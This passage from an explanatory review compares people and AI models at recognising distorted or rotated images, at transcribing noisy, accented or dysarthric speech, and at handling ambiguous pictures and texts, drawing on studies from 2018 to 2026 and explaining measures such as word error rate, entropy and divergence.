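| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With enough time, people recognised objects equally well in any pose, while the vision networks lost over 30 points. People fell to the networks' level only when they had 40 milliseconds. By 2024, only the two Gemini models scored almost as high as people with unlimited time.

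The gap between the 40- and 150-millisecond groups is the clearest evidence that time matters, because only the exposure time differed. In the unlimited test, people had already seen the images once, and the two names were on the screen from the start. Both could have helped, although Ollikka and colleagues expect that having seen the images before had a negligible effect.

Extra time may help people because, after roughly 80 milliseconds, later stages of the visual system begin to send signals back to earlier ones. The flickering noise probably disrupts this feedback. People with more time can also move their eyes to inspect several parts of an object. The five vision networks pass the image through their layers only once, so a longer exposure would not change their answers.

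People who had only 40 milliseconds to view an image still made different mistakes from the networks. All five networks called a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, but most people recognised it from its overall structure. People struggled with jellyfish because they had too little time to see more than a shape that could also be a lampshade. The networks recognised the jellyfish, presumably from the fine patterns on their bodies.

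The choice of images put the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues selected the poses using another network, EfficientNet, which had misidentified almost half of the rotated images. The wrong option was usually a name that EfficientNet had rated as likely. But even on the rotated images that EfficientNet got right, the best of the five networks scored 82% and people scored nearly 100%, so the selection explains only part of the gap.

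### Newer vision-language models

Most 2026 tests of vision-language models don't ask them to name a distorted or rotated object. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) asked nine open models whether an object had turned between two pictures, and they were right 84.2% of the time. When they had to judge roughly how far it had turned, they scored 39.2%, little better than guessing, while people scored 88.9%. Commercial models did better but followed the same pattern. A model might therefore name a rotated chair correctly but be unable to judge its angle.

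In *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Kumar (2026) asked 18 models to identify the distortion itself, such as a type of blur, from four options. The best model scored 61.9% and the average person 60.2%, but a majority vote among people reached 65.7%.

A distortion that looks mild to a person can be severe for a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested four families of open models on two sets of questions about images, altering the images in 49 ways. Slight distortions that displaced parts of the image often lowered scores more than changes in brightness or colour that looked much worse. A weak frosted-glass effect lowered scores by about eight points on one test, and the most damaging changes, such as stretching the image unevenly, lowered them by up to 34. The researchers tested no people, so the results show where models are fragile but not whether people or models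 recognise distorted images better.

The largest recent human lead is on hidden pictures. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests people and models on images in which a viewer has to combine many small parts to see a target. In some, the light and dark areas of an ordinary-looking scene form a word or an animal. Seven people averaged 66% across 12 types of image, while the best of 11 vision-language models, GLM-5V-Turbo, averaged 30%. On animals hidden in scenes, people scored 80% and no model scored more than about 5%.

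Newer models were not consistently better at this. GPT-4o averaged 22%, while the more recent GPT-5.5 averaged 16%. The models had one attempt and no tools, so the results do not cover systems that can crop or shrink an image before answering.

On four of the twelve types of image in *GestaltBench*, the best model for that type beat the human average.

| Type of image | Average person | Best model |
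|---|---|---|
| Animals reduced to sparse black-and-white patches | 71% | 88% |
| Text with some strokes covered | 63% | 78% |
| Mirrored text | 37% | 79% |
| Text split between letters and their shadows | 77% | 79% |
| Animals drawn with keyboard symbols | 69% | 47% |
| Words hidden in scenes | 83% | 8% |

The study tested only seven people, on 60 questions each. The researchers had also removed images whose targets people could not recognise, which favours people, as did Ollikka and colleagues' selection of poses. Unequal instructions do not explain the gap, because when three models answered exactly the same 60 questions as two of the people, the models scored between 18% and 30%, while the people averaged 67%.

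*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found the opposite result in a test of how viewers group parts of an image. People were right 71.9% of the time, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5 and 82.1% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. People are therefore not always better at seeing the whole picture. Their advantage in *GestaltBench* is greatest when a second, complete scene competes with the target.

### Practice and fine-tuning

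All of these tests measure robustness or something close to it. But people in the LAION-C experiment saw 300 images with the same distortion, so they may have improved during the test, while the models' weights stayed fixed. The researchers used different distortions in the warm-up to limit learning before the test, but they report no learning curves from the test.

Li and colleagues also measured how much a model could improve with training. They fine-tuned a large vision transformer on over 336,000 labelled images with the LAION-C distortions. None of the photographs came from the test set.

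| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Best person, without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 58.0% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 78.7% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 55.3% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 63.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 35.7% |

Accuracy on undistorted images fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The gains were largest on some of the hardest images. At the greatest strength of Vertical Lines, where people had beaten every model, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The figures for Geometric Shapes and Stickers are less certain, because the paper's results by strength do not match its averages.

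This experiment was meant to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to identify the object. It does not show that the model became better at handling unfamiliar images, since the distortions were no longer unfamiliar. The researchers also think the model probably learned cues that people would not use.

The 2018 experiments show how narrow such learning can be. Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch on each of several distortions, and each network easily beat people on its own distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which makes every pixel lighter or darker by a random amount, even though the two look much alike to a person. Networks trained on eight kinds of image at once handled all eight but reached only 11% to 14% accuracy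 on the type of noise left out of their training, where a specialised network scored over 70%.

People improve with practice too. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) trained 20 people on 800 noisy photographs over four sessions of about an hour. In each trial, a picture gradually emerged from random noise, and the person stopped it as soon as they could name the object. They then marked the parts that had helped them and received feedback. Over the sessions, people stopped the picture earlier and earlier but remained about 90% accurate.

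Before and after the training, the researchers measured how much noise people could tolerate in new photographs shown for 200 milliseconds. They mixed each photograph, S, with a noise image, N:

image = w × S + (1 − w) × N

Here w is the share of the photograph in the mixture, so a person who can recognise images at a lower w is more robust. The adaptive test adjusted w until the person was right 57% of the time. This level of w fell after training, which means people had learned something that carried over to pictures they had never seen.

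In a second experiment, 16 people trained only on animals and another 16 only on objects such as teapots and jeeps, with 400 images each. Both groups improved on new examples from their own categories, but neither improved significantly on the other group's. This suggests that they had learned how particular things look in noise rather than how to ignore noise in general. It also makes it unlikely that they had simply got used to the test, since that should have helped with every category. The evidence is stronger for the animal group, all 16 of whom improved.

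Jang and Tong fine-tuned six convolutional networks on the same 800 noisy images. The networks had previously seen only clear photographs and at first did far worse than people. After fine-tuning, they tolerated more noise than people had before practice, and about as much as people did after it. Unlike people, they also improved on categories outside their training. But when Jang and Tong first accustomed the networks to mild noise, further training helped only with the practised categories, as it had for people. One explanation is that people already have the general part of the skill from years of looking through rain, fog and poor light.

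*The Transfer of Object Learning after Training with Multiple Exemplars* (Baeck, Maes and colleagues, 2016) suggests that human learning can generalise a little further. People practised for three days on objects that flashed up briefly before another pattern replaced them. Practising with four examples of each object helped people recognise new examples more than practising with one did. Some of the benefit extended to completely new objects, but people may partly have been learning to cope with the brief display.

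The difference between 800 images and 336,000 does not show that people learn from 400 times fewer examples, because the distortions were different and Li and colleagues did not look for the smallest training set that would work. Jang and Tong's networks also needed only 800 noisy images to catch up with people, although the networks had already learned to recognise objects from the much larger ImageNet collection. A few hundred examples may be enough for people or networks to adapt to one kind of noise once they can recognise the objects.

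### Adapting without labels

Fine-tuning requires someone to label the new images. A car that drives into fog gets a stream of unlabelled images, but its model can still adapt to them by making its own predictions more confident.

The method relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's predictions are. If the model gives category k the probability pₖ, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

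For example, probabilities of 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% fox have an entropy of about 0.90. If they become 80%, 15% and 5%, the entropy falls to 0.61. It is zero when the model gives a single category 100%.

The adaptation repeats three steps. The model first predicts categories for a batch of unlabelled images. The software then averages the entropy of these predictions and calculates how a small change in each adjustable weight would affect that average. Finally, it adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average. Engineers often let the software adjust only the few weights that rescale signals between layers, so that most of what the model has learned stays intact.

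A simplified model with one adjustable weight shows why this can work. It gives every image a score x, and its probability that the image shows a dog is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − b))

The weight b is the boundary between the two categories, so images with scores above b count as dogs and those below it as cats. On clear images, cats score around −2 and dogs around 2, and b is 0. Suppose fog raises every score by the same amount.

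| Conditions | Typical cat score | Typical dog score | What lowering the entropy does to b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | −2 | 2 | Leaves it at 0 | Model separates cats and dogs |
| Light fog | −1 | 3 | Raises it towards 1 | Model separates them well again |
| Dense fog | 1 | 5 | Lowers it further and further | Model calls everything a dog |

In light fog, the cats are too close to the boundary, so the model classifies them with low confidence. Raising b to 1 moves the boundary back to the middle of the gap between the two groups, and the model's confidence rises for the right reason.

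In dense fog, both groups are already above the boundary. Raising b to 3 would correct the model's mistakes, but the method lowers b. If s = x − b is the distance of an image from the boundary, the slope of the entropy with respect to s is −s × p × (1 − p), so the entropy falls as the image moves further from the boundary on either side. Each image therefore pushes the model towards the answer it already rates as more likely, whether or not that answer is correct, because the correct answer does not appear in the formula. Here that answer is "dog" for every image, so the model ends up giving every cat a probability close to 1 of being a dog.

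Any model that adapts this way can fail like this, because giving the same answer to everything with complete confidence brings the entropy to zero. Mistakes can also build up, since each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. An unusual run of images can bias the model too. If a roadside camera records only lorries for an hour, the updates may push the model towards answering "lorry", and it may then misclassify the first bicycle. The method is also unsuitable for images with several valid labels, where a confident choice of one would be wrong.

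Engineers can reduce these risks by skipping images that the model classifies with very low confidence, or by periodically restoring the original weights. They can also reward the model for using a variety of categories in each batch. This prevents it from labelling every image a dog, but it causes errors when a batch contains only one category, as when every vehicle on the road is a lorry.

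## Who copes better with noisy speech and unfamiliar accents?

In 1997, Richard Lippmann concluded that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people when transcribing speech, as Huisman (2026) recounts in *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*. In more recent tests, the best systems have matched or outperformed people in many conditions, but people have remained more accurate in echoing rooms and on emergency radio.

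### Word errors and hearing thresholds

Researchers usually score a transcript by its word error rate, or WER. They line it up with a correct transcript, count the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I), and divide the total by the number of words in the correct version (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "please leave the keys with my neighbour" and a listener writes "please leave keys with my labour party". The listener has dropped "the", replaced "neighbour" with "labour" and added "party". That makes three errors against seven spoken words, a word error rate (WER) of 43%. Dropping "the" counts as much as getting "neighbour" wrong. A transcript with many added words can have a WER above 100%.

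The speech reception threshold is the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener recognises half the words, so a listener with a lower threshold tolerates more noise. The ratio compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the two are equal, and every additional 10 dB multiplies the power ratio by ten. If a person reaches 50% at −7 dB and a machine at −2 dB, the machine needs the speech to be about three times as powerful, relative to the noise, to do equally well.

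### Noise and echoes

In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) compared native British English listeners with two speech recognition systems, Meta's wav2vec 2.0 and OpenAI's Whisper. They added either pub noise or a steady hiss with the same balance of frequencies as speech, and some speakers wore cotton face masks.

People beat wav2vec 2.0 and the smaller version of Whisper at recognizing speech. The largest version of Whisper, trained on more than 500 years of speech, beat people in every condition except pub noise, where people had no clear lead. The University of Zurich's announcement, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, describes the pub noise result as a tie.

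People and machines also made different kinds of errors. When people missed something, they tended to write down a fragment of the sentence. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, while Whisper usually produced a complete, grammatical sentence but filled the gaps with false information. WER doesn't capture this difference, because it counts a missing word and an invented word as one error each. But invented text is harder for someone relying on the transcript to notice than a gap, because it reads as fluently as the correct sentences around it.

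Machines have more trouble than people with echoes. In *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper on sentences that audiologists use to diagnose hearing loss. In rooms with echoes and noise from a particular direction, Whisper's threshold for recognising speech was at least 5.9 dB worse than people's, meaning the speech had to be almost four times as powerful relative to the noise. This may be partly because people can compare the sound at their two ears, while Whisper receives a single channel.

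Language probably also accounts for much of the gap. The room tests were in German, and Whisper's threshold was 4.9 dB worse for German speech than for English. If the same difference applied in the echoing rooms, an English version of the test might show a gap of only about 1 dB. Hoffner and colleagues estimate that, without echoes, the largest Whisper model could beat people with normal hearing in US English. But on unpredictable US English sentences, it performed like someone with mild hearing loss. This seems to conflict with Patman and Chodroff's result, because their sentences were also difficult to predict. Differences in the sentences, noise or listeners could explain the disagreement.

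The choice of listeners matters. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, mixed Arabic sentences with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. Two systems, Whisper and the commercial service TurboScribe, transcribed the sentences, as did 20 sighted people with normal hearing, ten blind people and ten people with hearing loss. The table shows accuracy, calculated as 100% minus the word error rate.

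| Listener | +10 dB | +5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 98% | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| Sighted people | 95% | 88% | 75% | 60% |
| Whisper | 94% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| TurboScribe | 92% | 82% | 65% | 50% |
| People with hearing loss | 80% | 65% | 45% | 25% |

TurboScribe's threshold is therefore about −10 dB. Linear interpolation between the middle two columns gives a threshold of about −2.5 dB for people with hearing loss, who took off their hearing aids for the test. Sighted people did slightly better than both systems at every noise level, but the difference was not statistically significant. Blind people were 30 points ahead of Whisper in the loudest noise. Nine of the ten had been blind from birth, and earlier research suggests that the visual part of the brain helps to process sound in people born blind.

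People also did better on emergency radio, where the equipment compresses and distorts the voice. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), 29 people generally outperformed every version of Google Speech-to-Text and Whisper tested, although the set of recordings was small.

### Accents, children and older speakers

Speech recognition systems tend to do worse on children, older adults and regional accents than on typical adult speech. In *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026) compared these systems with native Dutch listeners at transcribing Dutch children, older Dutch adults and Flemish speakers. The systems did about as well as the listeners and sometimes better. Google Telephony, designed for phone calls, was the best of the systems.

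Huisman's thesis on child speech shows how uncertain a result like this is. Twenty people heard 40 sentences from children aged seven to eleven, once each.

| Listener | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Google Telephony | 12.8% |
| All people | 17.6% |
| Parents and caretakers | 18.0% |
| People without children in their care | 17.2% |
| Conformer, a system trained on Dutch speech | 18.5% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but with only 40 sentences of very uneven difficulty, the test could easily have missed a real lead for Google. The two sentences that people found hardest came from the same nine-year-old.

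The number of times people hear each sentence also matters. In a pilot, one person had a WER of 20.4% after hearing each sentence once and 13.7% after hearing it up to three times. That improvement of 6.7 percentage points is larger than the gap between people and Google Telephony, though some of it may have come from taking the test twice. Aldholmi let people replay sentences as often as they liked, because software has the whole recording available. Huisman allowed only one hearing, because people can't replay a conversation. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that the two studies measure different things.

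In Popa's *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech*, both systems made fewer errors than Dutch listeners. The listeners' mistakes included more misspellings and guesses that fitted the context, while the systems' mistakes included more unrelated words. A misspelling can raise a person's word error rate even when they heard the word correctly. Weng's *Human vs AI* found no significant difference between people and systems on older adults' speech, and the two may struggle with the same speakers.

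People can do better than machines on shorter clips. *Accented sentence and word recognition* compared 75 people with Whisper on sentences from speakers with US and Mexican Spanish accents. Whisper made more errors on the Spanish accents, and people were better at recognising single words cut out of the sentences. Hearing the whole sentence helped people recognise its last word only if the sentence made that word easy to predict, as in "The farmer milked the cows". Whisper improved somewhat with any sentence, even a nonsensical one. It may need longer clips than people do, or its training data may have included few single-word recordings.

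### How listeners adjust to an accent

These tests all measure robustness, but listeners also improve as they get used to a voice. Ann Bradlow and Tessa Bent showed in 2008 that people transcribe accented speech more accurately after training with the accent, and that stronger accents take longer to learn. *Processing changes when listening to foreign-accented speech* reviews this work. It also describes an experiment in which English speakers at first responded more slowly to a Spanish accent than to a native one, but the difference had shrunk after one minute. According to *From first encounters to longitudinal exposure*, people can become faster and more accurate with a Spanish or Mandarin accent within 18 sentences.

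Listeners can adapt to a speaker's pronunciation without being told what the speaker said, because they know which words exist. Cutler, Burchfield and Antoniou (2023), in *The Language-Specificity of Phonetic Adaptation to Talkers*, used a sound halfway between "f" and "s". A listener who hears it in the middle of "traffic" can tell it must be an "f", since "trassic" is not a word. After several such words, the listener starts to accept a wider range of sounds as "f". If the sound instead replaces the "s" in words like "insane", the listener starts to accept a wider range of sounds as "s".

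An accent can shift a whole set of vowels in the same way. *Linguistic Processing of Accented Speech Across the Lifespan* describes an artificial accent in which "witch" became "wetch". After listening to a few minutes of *The Wizard of Oz* in this accent, people were more willing to accept such pronunciations as real words.

But people do not always adapt. Cutler and colleagues found that native Mandarin speakers adjusted to the ambiguous sound in Mandarin but not in English, even though they recognised the English words well. *The Benefit of Salience* describes experiments in which French listeners failed to adapt to an unfamiliar regional accent. In *Generalized perceptual adaptation to second-language speech* (Bradlow, Bassard and Paller, 2023), the benefit of training on 60 sentences sometimes, but not always, carried over to speakers with other accents.

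Some of the early improvement also comes from getting used to the test. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, people improved fastest over the first ten trials, but they improved about as much with a native accent as with a foreign one.

### Does a model adapt like a person?

*In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation* (Roll, Graham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could adjust to a speaker through in-context learning. The model, Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, received up to 12 recordings with correct transcripts, then a new recording to transcribe. Twelve examples, or about 50 seconds of speech, cut the average word error rate by a relative 19.7%, from about 6% to just under 5%.

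| Speakers | No examples | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly native English speakers | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Second-language speakers | 6.5% | 10.5% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Mandarin speakers within that group | 7.4% | 11.4% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Native Spanish speakers living in the US | 12.7% | 9.5% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% |

Most of the gain came within the first six examples. Roll and colleagues write that the first example helped most, but their figures show this only for the Spanish speakers in the last row. For second-language speakers, one example raised the word error rate from 6.5% to 10.5%. For Mandarin speakers, even 12 examples brought no improvement; the error rate rose slightly, but that could be chance.

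One speaker accounts for roughly half of the total improvement across the 36 speakers in the experiment. This person is one of the seven Spanish speakers in the last row, and their WER fell from 63.9% to 41.0%, while the other six went from about 4.2% to 4.0%. Without this speaker, the relative reduction would be about 13%.

The first example may worsen the model's results because Microsoft had not trained it to learn speech recognition from examples, so it must first infer their purpose. Adding the label "Transcription:" before each transcript made the early results more stable, which supports this explanation. People also have to get used to a listening test, but they improved during the first trials of the experiment on foreign and native accents.

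Roll and colleagues call the model's adaptation human-like, but they tested no listeners. Their main evidence is that the model's learning curve falls quickly and then flattens, much as published curves for people do. That is weak evidence, because many kinds of learning slow down once the easiest improvements are gone. A model could produce a similar curve by learning only the format of the task. It might also learn to favour words that appear in the examples without learning anything about the accent. *In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition* (2026) treats these as separate kinds of adaptation, and controls the speaker, words and sounds in the examples to find out which of them help.

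Roll and colleagues also argue that it matters whose voice the model hears. With four to six examples, the WER was 4.5% when the examples came from the same speaker and 5.6% when they came from someone else with a similar accent. With more examples, the advantage disappeared. They suggest that the model first learns the individual voice and then the accent, as people may do. However, the WER for Korean speakers went from 4.5% with three examples to about 15% with four or five, then back to 4.3% with six, so a few very bad transcripts could have produced some of the apparent advantage. The evidence from people is also mixed, since Bradlow and colleagues found that training on the same speaker was not consistently better than training on a different one.

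The model also had an easier task than people usually face, because it received a correct transcript of every example. Suppose a speaker pronounces "ship" like "sheep". Someone who hears "the sheep sailed at noon" can work out that the speaker meant "ship", but "I saw a sheep" gives no reason to suspect a mistake. The listener then learns nothing about the accent, or learns something false. A transcript would show the intended word in both cases. People's usual task is more like that of an image model adapting to fog without labels, where a wrong guess can become the basis for the next one.

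Experimenters could make the comparison fairer by giving people subtitles. These might help, since *Linguistic Processing of Accented Speech Across the Lifespan* notes that written words can aid adaptation. Experimenters could also make the model learn from its own transcripts, mistakes included, which Roll and colleagues suggest as future work.

### Learning one difficult voice

Some voices take most listeners far more than a minute to understand. Dysarthria, a weakness or poor control of the muscles used in speaking, can make speech unintelligible to strangers. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) tested people and three general-purpose systems on one severely affected speaker. Both the listeners and the systems had an average word error rate (WER) above 70%. After fine-tuning on recordings of the speaker,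 the systems did better than the listeners, with a much lower WER that was still above 23%. This shows that the voice carried information that the listeners missed. It doesn't show that machines would learn the voice faster than people, because the systems had trained on this speaker.

*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) included listeners who already knew the speaker's voice. The Czech speaker has dysarthria and a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck for breathing. Eight strangers had a character error rate of 118%, so their transcripts contained more errors than the correct version had characters. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%. The best of them, at 42%, was significantly more accurate than the model personalised for this speaker. That assistant had a good idea of what the speaker was likely to say and was used to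 listening to recordings of them, whereas the other three normally relied on seeing the speaker and checking what they meant.

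## Do people and models notice when something has more than one meaning?

An ambiguous picture or sentence has no single right answer, unlike a recording of speech, which usually has one correct transcript. Researchers therefore ask many people what the picture shows or the sentence means, then check whether a model's answers are spread across the interpretations in the same way.

### Comparing two spreads

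Suppose 100 people look at a drawing, and 60 say "duck" and 40 say "rabbit". A model gives "duck" a probability of 99% and "rabbit" 1%. If the majority answer counts as correct, the model is right, but it assigns almost no probability to a reading that 40 people chose.

Entropy shows part of the problem, since it is 0.67 for the people's answers and only 0.06 for the model's less spread-out ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence goes further and measures how badly the model's probabilities, q, fit the human shares, p:

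D(p‖q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

For the drawing, this gives 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.01), or about 1.18 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A perfect match would give zero.

| Model's probabilities | Right by majority? | Entropy | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% duck, 1% rabbit | Yes | 0.06 | 1.18 |
| 60% duck, 40% rabbit | Yes | 0.67 | 0 |
| 40% duck, 60% rabbit | No | 0.67 | 0.08 |

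The model in the last row gets the majority answer wrong, but it is much closer to people than the model in the first row. Its entropy is identical to people's even though it favors the other answer, so comparing only entropies would not show the difference.

If a model gives zero probability to an answer that even one person chose, the divergence is infinite. Researchers often avoid this problem by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each spread of answers with the average of the two and cannot exceed 0.69 nats. For the 99-to-1 model, it is 0.14 nats.

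When a model doesn't reveal its probabilities, a researcher can ask it the same question many times and count the answers. Researchers also need answers from many people. If a population would split 60 to 40 over what a drawing shows, three people picked at random would still all agree 28% of the time, and the drawing would look unambiguous.

Early work in this area relied on three collections, including CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI. CIFAR-10H, from 2019, has about 50 human judgements for each of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories. Joshua Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained on the full range of judgements performed better on unfamiliar images than networks trained on a single label per picture. ChaosNLI, from 2020, has 100 human judgements per item on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models of the time were nearly perfect on items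 where people agreed but barely beat guessing where people were divided. The second result is less bad than it sounds, because the majority answer is close to arbitrary when people split almost evenly.

AmbiEnt, a dataset from 2023, contains sentences with several readings and is used to test whether models can state those readings. Human judges accepted 32% of GPT-4's attempts, compared with 90% of the readings in the dataset. The AmbiEnt study also examined how models continue an ambiguous sentence, according to *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026). A model that allows for both readings should assign a fairly high probability to a continuation of either one.

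### Do models disagree where people do?

By 2026, models disagreed with one another over many of the same texts that people did. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no classification from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers, who were all doctoral students, and 13 language models classified 100 texts per study using the same written instructions.

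Pairs of researchers agreed 99% of the time on average about negative campaigning, but only 53% of the time about emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. Models agreed less with people on the tasks where people agreed less with each other. In the seven studies with better human agreement, agreement between people averaged 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. All the models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 when compared with people. In the other seven studies, agreement between people averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

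Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among the models on a single text as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

| Studies | Texts on which all three people agreed | Texts that divided them |
|---|---|---|
| Higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

If two of the 13 models disagreed with the other 11 on every text, the score would be 0.26. So most of the models usually gave the same answer even on texts that divided people, but they disagreed about three times as much on those texts as on the others. A group of 165 online workers also disagreed more about the texts that had divided the models. Disagreement among models is therefore an easy way to find texts that people are likely to read differently.

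The comparison may slightly favour the models because GPT-5.5 helped write the instructions. Three coders are also too few to detect every ambiguous text, so a larger group would probably have disagreed about some of the texts they agreed on.

### What does human disagreement mean?

One view is that disagreement in human answers is information researchers should keep, since careful people can read the same sentence differently without anyone making a mistake. The opposing view is that much of the disagreement comes from people who weren't paying attention or who knew different things, and that a model should not imitate them.

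Nakamura and colleagues' strongest evidence for the first view comes from a task on which people had shown little agreement, deciding whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics. They rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then coded the same texts again. Agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between people and several of the models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models did worse, perhaps because the instructions had become more complicated.

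Seeing the texts a second time may have helped the people a little, but carelessness probably does not explain most of their earlier disagreement. The result also complicates using the spread of answers as a target, because the ambiguity was partly in the question, and a model that perfectly matched the first set of answers would have reproduced a fault in the instructions.

The online workers provide some evidence for the other view. They agreed with the three researchers much less than the recent models did, and inattention is a plausible reason. Even a little carelessness can make an image seem ambiguous. Suppose everyone who looks at a photograph sees a cat, but one answer in ten is a random click on one of ten categories. "Cat" then gets 91% of the answers and each other category gets 1%. The entropy is 0.50, not far below the 0.67 of the duck and rabbit, though nothing in the photograph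 is ambiguous. The spread of answers can help distinguish the two, because random clicks fall across all the categories while real ambiguity usually produces only a few common answers, but this doesn't work in a yes-or-no task.

Attentive people can also give different answers because of what they know or have recently seen. Wiseman and Watt (2025), in *Do ambiguous images provide psychological insights?*, describe a Swiss experiment in which people tended to see the duck-rabbit, a drawing of a head that could belong to either animal, as a rabbit around Easter and as a duck in October. In another experiment, Australians were more likely than Americans to see a kangaroo in a figure that could also be a whale. These answers aren't errors, but the mix of answers depends on who took part and when. Disagreement is the best evidence of ambiguity when careful people have the same information and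 can see why others answered differently.

A split in answers does not show that anyone noticed the ambiguity. If 60 of 100 people say an ambiguous drawing is a duck and 40 say it is a rabbit, each person may have seen only one animal, or all of them may have seen both and picked one. A model could also split its answers 60 to 40 without being able to describe either reading, and its developer could produce that split by adding randomness to its choices.

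### Ducks, rabbits and switching

Wiseman and Watt told 300 people that the duck-rabbit could be viewed in different ways and asked what they had seen first. Of these, 213 said they saw the duck first, 85 the rabbit, and two neither. The same people disagreed much less about a drawing that shows both a horse and a seal, with 275 seeing the horse first.

People often miss a second reading. *Children struggle beyond preschool-age* (Rafetseder, Schuster and colleagues, 2019) describes older experiments in which adults who did not know that a figure was ambiguous hardly ever saw it change. About half of the adults who knew there was another reading, but not what it was, found it.

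Rafetseder and colleagues showed people 15 drawings in which one animal gradually turned into another. The 76 adults named the new animal at about the eighth drawing, which was the most ambiguous. The 66 children, aged three to five, named it at about the twelfth, so they kept to their first interpretation well after the drawings had begun looking more like the second animal.

Once people know both readings, they usually see one at a time. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that could be facing either of two ways. According to *Novel method to measure temporal windows based on eye movements*, each reading of it lasts a few seconds before the other takes over. People can hold on to one reading longer if they try, but *Perceptual Awareness and Its Relationship with Consciousness* notes that switches still happen against their will.

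People can switch between two readings of a figure without knowing that it is ambiguous. In *Rapid Perceptual Switching of a Reversible Biological Figure*, 17 people watched a moving figure that could be seen as walking in either of two directions, after the researchers told them it would sometimes turn round. Some reported several hundred turns in ten minutes, and most were surprised to learn afterwards that the figure had never turned. They had seen both readings but thought the figure itself was changing.

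When something has two readings, models mostly report only one. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) tested 12 models on 29 images with two readings. Most models strongly preferred one reading, and changing the colour or brightness rarely altered the preference. It often differed from the reading people saw first, but that comparison used only three people. A better comparison used eight versions of a picture that shows either a vase or two faces. Viewers in an earlier study of 70 people favoured the vase in versions where the faces merged into the background, but the models did not.

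More recently, *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) found closer similarities between people and five models from the LLaVA family, which connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model. All five favoured the duck in the upright duck-rabbit, but turning the picture slightly or adding "It's Easter" to the question made the rabbit more likely. Because a model may have memorised the famous drawing, the researchers also generated 50 new images that change from one animal to another when rotated. Most gave similar results.

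When one of the models was asked to list every animal in the picture, it gave answers naming more than one animal only about 10% of the probability for the new images, even at the angle where the two readings were equally likely. For pictures of a duck beside a rabbit, it gave such answers at least 98%. The models also answered that the duck-rabbit contained one object, which would make naming one animal a reasonable answer, so this does not prove that the model lacked the other reading. With a different image, which can be seen as a raven or a bear, three of the five models gave 43% to 51% of the probability to answers naming both animals. Those three were also less confident that the picture contained a single object.

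Takatsuki and colleagues did not test whether models switch between interpretations as people do. People's view of a figure changes while they keep looking at it, but these models encode a picture once and then produce words, so a different answer on a second attempt would show only that the choice of words had varied. The researchers suggest a closer comparison would use models that can zoom in on or crop the picture to gather new visual evidence.

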